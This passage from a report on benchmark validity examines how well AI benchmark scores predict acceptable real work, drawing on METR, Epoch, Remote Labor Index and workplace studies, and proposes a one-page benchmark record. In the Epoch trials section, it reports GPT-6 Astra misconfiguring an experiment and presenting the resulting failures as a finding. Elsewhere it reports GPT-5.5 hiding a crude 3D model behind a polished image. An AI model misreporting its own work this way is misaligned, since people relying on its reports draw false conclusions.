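Epoch combines such results into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. In the model behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the expected score is

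1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Suppose *α* is 0.1 and a model has a capability of 160. It should score about 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 150 and 27% on one of difficulty 170. Epoch can make this prediction before anyone runs the model on the second benchmark, as long as other models' results have already shown how difficult it is.

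Nobody has estimated *D* or *α* for a company's own invoices. The company can use the index to judge which of two agents will probably do better on them, but it can't predict that an agent will get 73% right until someone has run several models on those invoices and checked the results.

Even the ranking is less certain than the correlations suggest, because newer models beat older ones on almost everything. For example, two benchmarks could test the same 16 models, four from each of four generations. If every model beat all the models from earlier generations on both benchmarks, but the benchmarks ranked the models within each generation in opposite orders, the correlation between the two full rankings would still be 0.88. A buyer who used one benchmark to predict how the four newest models rank on the other would get the order exactly backwards.

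Epoch gives a similar warning about its own figures. Its data for one benchmark cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on nearly any test.

How current models rank can depend on the kind of work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164. On software-engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164.

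### What hiring tests predict

Employers have made similar predictions for much longer. In a work-sample test, a job applicant does a small piece of the job, such as repairing an engine or typing a letter. Personnel researchers then compare the test results of the applicants who were hired with their performance on the job, usually as rated by a supervisor.

For years, textbooks gave the correlation between work-sample scores and job performance as 0.54, which would have made work samples one of the best ways to choose staff. Roth, Bobko and McFarland reviewed the evidence again in 2005 and found a correlation of 0.33 after correcting for the unreliability of the performance ratings. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimates for many other selection methods but kept 0.33 for work samples. That put work samples slightly above tests of general cognitive ability (0.31) and below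 structured interviews (0.42).

A correlation of 0.33 is useful but modest. If test results and job performance both follow a normal distribution, about 61% of the people in the top half on the test will also be in the top half on the job, compared with 50% if the employer had picked at random. With a correlation of 0.54, that share would be 68%. So even when people take a test made of real work, their scores leave most of the differences in their later performance unexplained.

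The result for people may not apply to AI models. Some differences suggest that tests should predict better for models than for people. A tester can give a model hundreds of tasks instead of one afternoon's worth, and the company can then use the same version of the model. Models also differ from one another far more than the applicants on a shortlist do, which tends to raise correlations.

In other ways, a hiring test predicts usable work better than a benchmark does. An applicant who can repair an engine can usually also ask a customer what is wrong with the car, so employers can take many abilities for granted without testing them. A model may write excellent code and still fail to notice that a file is missing. Developers can also train a model on tasks much like the ones in a benchmark, which is harder to do with an applicant who sees the test once.

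Personnel researchers don't treat a test score as a measure of how much of the job someone can do. A typist who scores 80% on a typing test might be the best candidate, but nobody would conclude that the typist can do 80% of a secretary's job. People fairly often draw that kind of conclusion about AI systems from their benchmark scores.

### The same patches, judged by maintainers

SWE-bench Verified is a good place to test such a conclusion because its tasks come from real software projects whose maintainers decide which changes to accept. Brand and Denain found that the benchmark consists mostly of small repairs. Its annotators estimated that an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of the tasks within an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain concluded in 2025 that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models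 can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own.

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether maintainers would accept patches that AI agents had already written for the benchmark. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of them, and METR included the other 31 to find out whether good patches were failing the tests. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they would in their normal work, without being told who or what had written them.

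METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches. The projects had accepted every one of them years earlier, but the maintainers now accepted only 68%. Standards may have changed, and two maintainers can disagree about the same patch. METR therefore treated 68% as the best result anyone could expect and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

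On average, the models' raw acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below their score on the tests. After the adjustment, the gap was 24.2 points. If *a* is the average test score and *m* the average raw acceptance rate, then

*a* − *m* = 34.9 and *a* − *m*/0.68 = 24.2

The calculated test score is about 58%, while the raw acceptance rate is about 23% and the adjusted rate about 33%. On either acceptance measure, the test score greatly overstates the share of the agents' fixes that maintainers would accept.

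The size of the adjusted gap is uncertain because the 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches. Chance could easily have moved that baseline by 13 points in either direction, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. A baseline of 55% would shrink the gap to about 16 points, and a baseline of 81% would widen it to about 30.

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the code didn't solve the problem, it broke something else in the project, or its quality was too low, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 was hardly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at getting patches accepted, but more of its failures were only about quality. Among the newer models, GPT-5 had noticeably more trouble with quality than Anthropic's models did.

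The models had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. The review was lenient in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to write.

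METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. Among the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, it found a good patch for only one issue, although OpenAI's audit suggests that faulty tests are more common than that. Adjusting for METR's rate of one in 27 hardly changed the results.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 now scores 98.2% on the same benchmark, but METR's results can't show how many of that model's patches a maintainer would accept. Some evidence suggests that acceptance was rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference mostly disappears when METR includes only the models that were the best of their time. An earlier, smaller METR comparison covered one model and 18 tasks. METR's own staff reviewed those patches, which were far larger, so the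 two studies don't replicate each other.

### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has both a general index and a set of real tasks, so it can compare the two directly. The tests began in February 2026, when Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried to get AI agents to do parts of his job. The agents failed every task. Epoch AI presented the trial as a way to track progress by picking tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the process.

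The larger October version had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each of the six models had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got one attempt per task and no human help.

The graders' rubrics set out what Epoch would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models averaged 65% and still failed, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if a person had submitted it. Models may also earn the easiest points first, so 65% of the points doesn't necessarily mean that 65% of the work is done.

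In one research task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Most of the experiment may have been fine, but a colleague who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion from it.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

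The results from the two months look like this:

| | Capabilities index | Average on Epoch's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Roughly tied with Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | Roughly tied with GPT-6.2 Astra | 82% |

In October, the model that was ahead on the index did no better on Epoch's work. In November, two models that the index could barely separate were 17 points apart. (Epoch keeps recalculating the index, which is why these October figures are slightly higher than Lee's.)

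With so few tasks, much of the 17-point gap could be due to chance. If the November test also had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error on the average difference would be about 17 points. The true gap could then be almost nothing or more than 30 points.

The finding that no model met the standard is also weaker than it sounds. Even if the 11 tasks were a random sample of Epoch's work, a model that failed all of them could still be able to do up to about 24% of such tasks. The sample wasn't quite random, because Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop tasks once models can do them, failures on the rest show little about how much work AI has already taken over.

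The tests are still good evidence about the particular tasks, because Epoch knows what it would accept from its staff and can point to the mistakes. A company with different standards would have to judge for itself, perhaps about a much less demanding report.

### Freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has far more tasks than Epoch's test and uses a similar standard. It contains 240 projects, most from Upwork freelancers who had already done the work for pay. Each project has the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects include product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

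The collection covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required physical labor and ones whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They left out back-end programming because it was hard to evaluate on their web platform. They also excluded projects that required conversations with the client, so the scores provide little evidence about work where the client keeps changing the brief.

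Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether it is unacceptable to a reasonable client, acceptable and as good as the professional's, or better. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that get either of the last two verdicts. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

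There is no verdict for work that is weaker than the professional's but good enough for the client. This could matter a lot, because the experts in GDPval judged about half of GPT-5's losing deliverables as acceptable but weaker. The automation rate may therefore understate how much work clients would accept, especially at a lower price.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. As with weak models on GDPval, chance could account for much of this agreement. Evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time, but only about half the time if the automation rate were near 40%.

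In October 2025, the best agent completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). That same month, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval. Both benchmarks used real work and compared the AI's output with a professional's, but someone relying on GDPval would have thought that AI was close to matching professionals, while someone relying on the other benchmark would have thought it could do almost none of their work. GDPval's tasks were shorter and mostly produced ordinary office files, which probably explains much of the difference.

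The score has risen quickly since then. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's November figures are 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also had the same score on Epoch's index in October, so in this case the index predicted the result on paid work quite well.

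Part of the improvement came from the harness. By July, agents had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent also played a demanding client and sent work back for revision.

The percentages can also give a misleading picture of the pace of progress. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses, a model scoring near zero has to improve a lot before its score rises much. Going from 2.5% to 15.8% takes a capability gain about 1.5 times as large as going from 15.8% to 41.3%, even though the second step adds almost twice as many percentage points.

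### A judge that ranked well and counted badly

Evaluating the projects by hand is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted its threshold until its overall acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. They then used it on two new models:

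| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.90, but it accepted two to three times as much of the new models' work as they did. One of GPT-5.5's floor-plan projects suggests why. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge had to open the 3D file and look at the shapes to notice this, and the AI judge couldn't use the software well enough to do that reliably.

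Lyu and Thompson found the same pattern in ratings of shorter tasks. Here, though, the researchers had already corrected the judge, and the correction stopped working as soon as the models changed. Better models may produce work whose faults are harder to see, and a threshold set on older models doesn't account for that.

Correcting SWE-bench scores with METR's results would raise a similar problem. In that study, the adjusted acceptance rate was about 58% of the average test score. Multiplying a new model's score by 0.58 would assume that the same share of its passing patches would be accepted, but METR found that the models it studied differed in how and why their patches failed.

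The length of a project doesn't reliably predict whether AI can complete it either. In coding, work that takes people longer is usually harder for AI, so researchers sometimes describe a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern on the Remote Labor Index. Models took minutes to finish some pieces of digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

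### What happens to output at work

Even a perfect measure of acceptable work wouldn't show how much more a company will produce, because that also depends on what the employees do with the work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output using AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. That is encouraging, because a lot of bad code would probably have led to more reversals. But the developers were working to a target, and splitting one change into two also raises the count. The reversal rate also misses code that works well enough to keep but is hard to change later.

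Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. If both percentages applied to the same group of developers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2).

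Part of the reason may be that other steps limit what a team can finish. Suppose a team spends 40 hours a week writing code and 20 hours reviewing it, and each change takes two hours to write and one to review. It finishes 20 changes a week. If AI halves the writing time, the team can write 40 changes, but it can still review only 20. Its output rises only if it moves time from writing to reviewing. Moving ten hours would let it finish 30 changes a week, a 50% increase.

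These studies measure the effect of giving people AI, compared with what the same people would have done without it. A benchmark measures how an agent performs on tasks that someone else has chosen, so its score can easily be a poor guide to that effect. An agent that fails at half its tasks can still save a lot of time if its failures are obvious and the developer uses it only where it works. One that succeeds 90% of the time can slow people down if they have to check everything carefully to find the failures. METR found in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, when the best models were solving 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.

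Workplace results can't confirm or refute a benchmark score by themselves. If releases rise by 30%, the agent may have written poor code, or it may have written excellent code that waited weeks for a reviewer. To find out which, researchers would have to follow individual changes from first draft to release and record where each one stopped.

### Choosing a system and relying on it

There is fairly good evidence that benchmarks help in choosing among systems when the differences are large. A company deciding between this year's best model and one from two years ago can safely go by the index. When two leading models are a few points apart, their order may depend on the type of work, and Epoch's November results suggest that models with equal scores can differ noticeably on a real job. In that case, a benchmark for the work the company wants done should be a better guide than a general index.

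Claims about how much work a system can do have much less support. In METR's study, the same patches averaged 58% or 33% depending on who judged them. Artificial Analysis found a still larger difference in June 2026 on AA-Briefcase, its benchmark of long business projects. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the rubric criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. A buyer could reasonably have chosen Fable 5 because it ranked first, but would still have had good reason to review its work.

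A benchmark score can overstate or understate how much usable work an AI can do, depending on the benchmark and the job. The benchmark's tests can reject good patches, METR's agents had no chance to revise, and the Remote Labor Index has no category for weaker but acceptable work. An employer therefore can't correct the scores by taking a fixed percentage off each one.

A company can use benchmarks to pick two or three candidate models and then try them on some of its own work. If the people who would receive the results judge 100 randomly chosen jobs, they can estimate the share that is acceptable to within about 10 percentage points. Reynolds calls this replacement, and the company would have to repeat it after changing the model.

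## How to record and report the distinctions

A company choosing two or three models to try on its own work usually relies on published scores. To choose well, it needs to know what each score covers, but that information is often scattered across a paper, a dataset and the test code. Hua and colleagues propose putting it on one page, using the framework's four fields.

### The one-page record

| Field | What to write down | Where to look |
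|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kinds of work the required product depends on | The prompt, and the paper for what the designers say they are testing |
| Tested setting | The materials and which of them are authoritative, the tools, the agent's role and authority, the state of files and systems at the start, and the stage of the workflow | The prompt, the attached files and the harness's code and settings |
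| Required work product | What the agent must leave behind, with the words that state each requirement | The prompt, the attached files and the designers' claim |
| Evaluated result | Each property that the grader checks | The test code, answer key or rubric |

A record describes a single task, so describing a whole benchmark with varied tasks requires records for a sample that includes each main type of task.

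A designer who wants to claim that an agent prepares ledgers for a payments clerk can work through the distinctions in order by naming the activity (record-keeping), choosing the invoices and tools, finding out what the clerk needs from the ledger, and only then writing the grader.

An auditor has to work from what the designers published and label any other requirement as an inference. It helps to write down the required product before opening the test code, because an auditor who has just read six tests of a file's path and format can easily mistake the path and format for the whole task.

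The auditor then looks for a check on each requirement and sorts the unchecked ones into evaluation gaps and scope boundaries.

The four fields don't cover everything a reader needs. They leave out sampling, the reliability of graders, robustness and fairness, which Hua and colleagues treat as separate questions. They also omit the model, its version and the date of the test. These three details belong in a supported claim, so it makes sense to add them at the top of the page.

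### A record for SWE-bench Verified

Hua and colleagues use SWE-bench to explain what a tested setting is, but they didn't fill in all four fields for it. For SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version, the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Represented activity | Mostly troubleshooting: diagnosing a reported fault in a program and fixing it |
| Tested setting | One issue and a snapshot of the code from one of 12 open-source Python projects. Someone has already reported the problem. The agent can't ask that person anything, and the task ends before code review. Whoever runs the test chooses the harness. |
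| Required work product | A change to the code that resolves the issue and leaves the rest of the program working |
| Evaluated result | Whether the changed code passes two groups of tests that the agent never sees |

The activity label is approximate. "Troubleshooting" fits a reported fault well, but in the Pylint task the users wanted their diagrams to show something new, which is closer to design. An exact count of each activity would require reading all 500 issues.

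The harness is the hardest entry to complete, because it differs from one published score to the next. Epoch AI publishes the code that defines its SWE-bench Verified runs, but notes that others who run benchmarks often don't report their prompt or temperature (a setting that controls how much a model's output varies). These details can affect scores even on a test without agents. The Decoder reports that Epoch compared four software libraries for running benchmarks and found that their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the same model scored from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

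Comparing the required product with the evaluated result gives the following:

| Requirement | Where it appears | Does the grading check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported problem is gone | The issue | Only on the inputs the tests try | Small evaluation gap |
| The rest of the program still works | The benchmark's description of its tests | Only where the tests cover it | Small evaluation gap |
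| The change includes a new test | Possibly the project's guidelines for contributors | No | Depends on the project |
| The maintainers would accept the change | Neither the task nor the claim | No | Scope boundary |
| The change runs safely once deployed | Neither the task nor the claim | No | Scope boundary |

The new test is a borderline case. Open-source projects often keep their contributor guidelines in the same repository as the code, so the agent receives them with the snapshot. The framework counts attached files as part of the task, so if the guidelines require a test with every fix, the test is a stated requirement and the missing check for it is an evaluation gap. Another auditor could argue that the guidelines are for people who want the project to adopt their code, which the agent isn't trying to do.

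Whether maintainers would accept a patch is outside the benchmark's scope, but it matters a great deal to a buyer, since METR's reviewers rejected many patches that had passed the tests.

Some tests in SWE-bench Verified also check for something the task never required, such as the function name in the Pylint task. The framework's rule doesn't cover this fault, which is neither an evaluation gap nor a scope boundary. To catch such tests, an auditor also has to work from each test back to the task, looking for the words that require what the test checks.

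The record is now complete enough to state what a score supports. For the 98.2% that Mercor reports for Claude Opus 5.5, the supported claim is roughly this:

*In 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, in the harness used for that run, was given 500 written issues from 12 open-source Python projects, mostly troubleshooting, each with a snapshot of the code, and for 98.2% of them it produced a change that passed the benchmark's hidden tests.*

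This is true even if the model remembered some of the original fixes. A buyer who wants to know how well it repairs unfamiliar code would need a score on issues newer than its training data.

### Do different people fill it in alike?

Readers need to know how often two careful people would fill in the same record differently. Hua and colleagues measured agreement on the 12 fields for their three example tasks, one each from GDPval, OfficeQA Pro and APEX-SWE. A second coder fully agreed with the original entries on seven fields. Two of the other five were activity labels. After the team clarified its definitions, a third coder fully agreed on ten.

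The rise from seven to ten is encouraging, but with so few fields it could easily be chance. The team had also learned from these three tasks which definitions needed work, so the third coder's result may be better than it would be on new tasks. Most entries are descriptions in the coder's own words, so someone also had to judge whether two descriptions matched.

The coders agreed more often when the question was narrower. In the audit of APEX-SWE's test code, two coders only had to choose among three levels, and they agreed on 21 of 25 tasks.

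Three of the four disagreements came from unclear definitions. In the upload task, for example, the column headings appear both in the prompt and in users.csv, and the definitions didn't make clear whether a test of the headings counts as a test of source content. The team decided that it does, and that an access key created while the program runs isn't source content. The definitions already covered the fourth disagreement, which was about whether a product's ID appears next to the right title.

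The third coder's perfect agreement came on the same tasks the team used to clarify these rules, so the first round is a better guide to how well coders agree. By Caban's proposed thresholds, its kappa of about 0.73 would be high enough for exploratory work (0.67) but too low for scoring that decides whether a company deploys a system (0.80). The comparison is rough because "none", "partial" and "full" form an ordered scale, and an unweighted kappa ignores the order.

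All the coders belonged to the team that wrote the framework, so they had probably discussed the definitions more than any outside user will. A stronger test would have outsiders use the written instructions to code tasks that the team hasn't coded. GDPval alone has 219 other public tasks.

### How the verdicts changed

The team also disagreed with its own earlier verdicts. In May, it judged that a good score on OfficeQA Pro supported a claim about analysis grounded in the documents. In the revision, it says that a correct number doesn't show that the agent used the documents.

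The revision is right about what the grader checks. The May verdict was still a reasonable inference for this benchmark, because models rarely gave an exact answer without the documents. Readers can judge such an inference if the record separates what the grader checks from what a reader infers from a pass.

An August draft of the GDPval entries labeled the grants-office task "inspection + design", listed "fixed reference materials" in the setting, and gave expert comparison as the only grading method. The current version, from November, labels the activity as design alone, lists the federal rules as named but not supplied, and adds the public rubric to the grading.

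GDPval's designers do supply reference files with many tasks, so the August entry would have been correct for a typical task. For the second round of coding, the team filled in the setting and the evaluated result from each task's own files, and separated the supplied materials from those only mentioned in the prompt. Auditors should do this from the start, because a benchmark's paper describes what its tasks have in common and can be wrong about any one of them.

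A record should give the version of the public files and the date the auditor read them. Designers correct tests and prompts after publication, so two auditors who disagree may have read different versions. Auditors also can't always reach the official files. In October, the team had to use a copy of the APEX-SWE files hosted elsewhere.

### Other ways to document a test

Standard forms for AI go back at least to 2018, when Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. A datasheet describes a dataset's purpose, collection method, contents and suitable uses. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe a model's intended uses, limitations and test results, including results for different groups of people.

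For the invoice test, a datasheet would show where the 40 invoices came from, and a model card might report that the agent passed. A reader of both could still miss that the grader checked only the total.

EvalCards, by Dhar and colleagues, come closer, because they describe how someone ran an evaluation. According to Caban, the template is organized around reproducibility, accessibility and accountability, but it has no field for agreement between graders, and he wants to add one. The one-page record could use that field too.

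Another approach is to score the benchmark itself. For *BetterBench* (2024), Reuel, Hardy and colleagues interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users of models, and drew up 46 criteria covering a benchmark's design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. They then scored 24 benchmarks, giving 15 points for meeting a criterion fully, 10 for meeting it partly, 5 for only mentioning it and 0 otherwise. At least two members of the team reviewed each benchmark independently and then had to agree on a score. The team found large differences in quality, and most benchmarks didn't report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate.

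Two of the 14 design criteria overlap with the one-page record: whether the designers describe how the ability they are testing becomes a task, and whether they describe how people should or shouldn't interpret the score. A benchmark with no points for these two and full marks for the other twelve would still average 12.9 on design, above the 10 that Reuel and colleagues consider reasonably good. The criteria also concern only whether designers give an interpretation, so someone still has to read the test code to find out whether it supports that interpretation.

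Government guidance is mostly about how to run a test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists its AI 800-2 guidance as an initial public draft. It released the draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The practices are voluntary and cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. In November, the NIST center that produced this guidance published a draft on another kind of evaluation, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until February 22.

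The first two practices in AI 800-2 are to define an evaluation's objective and to select benchmarks that meet it. (Comments from Princeton University urge NIST to make reliability an objective too, since accuracy alone isn't enough.) A filled-in record would help with the selection by letting an evaluator compare the objective with what each benchmark grades.

Official guidance leaves largely open how far a result applies outside the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science puts the interpretation of results outside the scope of its guide and refers readers to AI 800-2 for more on testing agents. NIST acknowledges that people generalize some results beyond the test setting without justification, and lists this as a problem that needs research.

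### When the information is missing

A reporting form is useful only if the benchmark's designers have published the information that goes in it. In October 2026, Epoch AI tried to review eight benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that it graded one as "Verified" and three as "Flawed", and that it didn't have enough information for a verdict on the other four.

Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common this is, and Epoch may not have picked them at random. But researchers who specialize in benchmarks couldn't reach a conclusion about half of them, so an ordinary buyer would probably do no better. One of the BetterBench researchers describes the same difficulty in the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, and recalls finding only one blog post with guidance when setting out to build a benchmark.

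An auditor who can't find an answer should write "not reported" instead of guessing from similar benchmarks. A plausible guess would hide that the information is missing, but a buyer who sees "not reported" under "evaluated result" knows what to ask the vendor.

### Costs and what nobody has tested

A designer should be able to fill in the record quickly, since it mostly consists of decisions they have already made. An auditor needs much more time, especially for comparing tasks with tests. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 reviews by engineers to cover just over a quarter of the benchmark.

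Checking a random sample of tasks takes less work than checking every task, but the result is less precise. If an auditor checked 50 tasks and found serious faults in ten, the true share for the whole benchmark could be from about 10% to 34%.

Publishing the record can also weaken the benchmark. A designer who announces that the tests check a file's headings but not its rows tells developers which shortcut will pass. It is better to fill in the record before release and add the missing check. If that isn't possible, the designer can keep the tests private, but buyers still need to know about the gap.

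A designer can also fill in every field and reveal very little, for example by entering "office work" under activity and "quality of the output" under evaluated result. An outside reader could test such entries by trying to name a submission that would fail.

No trial has yet shown that the record changes how people design benchmarks or what they claim from the scores. To run the design experiment that Hua and colleagues suggest, researchers could give two groups of designers the same brief, such as designing a test of record-keeping. One group should fill in the record and the other a general checklist that takes just as long, because extra time spent thinking about the test might by itself improve the benchmarks. Outsiders could then count the requirements that each group's benchmarks leave unchecked.

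Testing how the record affects the claims people draw from a score requires a separate trial. Researchers could show some buyers the score with the record and others the score alone, then ask which work they would give the agent. But many people learn of a score secondhand, from a news story or a sales presentation that may leave out the record, just as accounts of the 2023 job estimates often left out the warning attached to them. A realistic trial would therefore have one group write about the score and a second group read only what the first had written.
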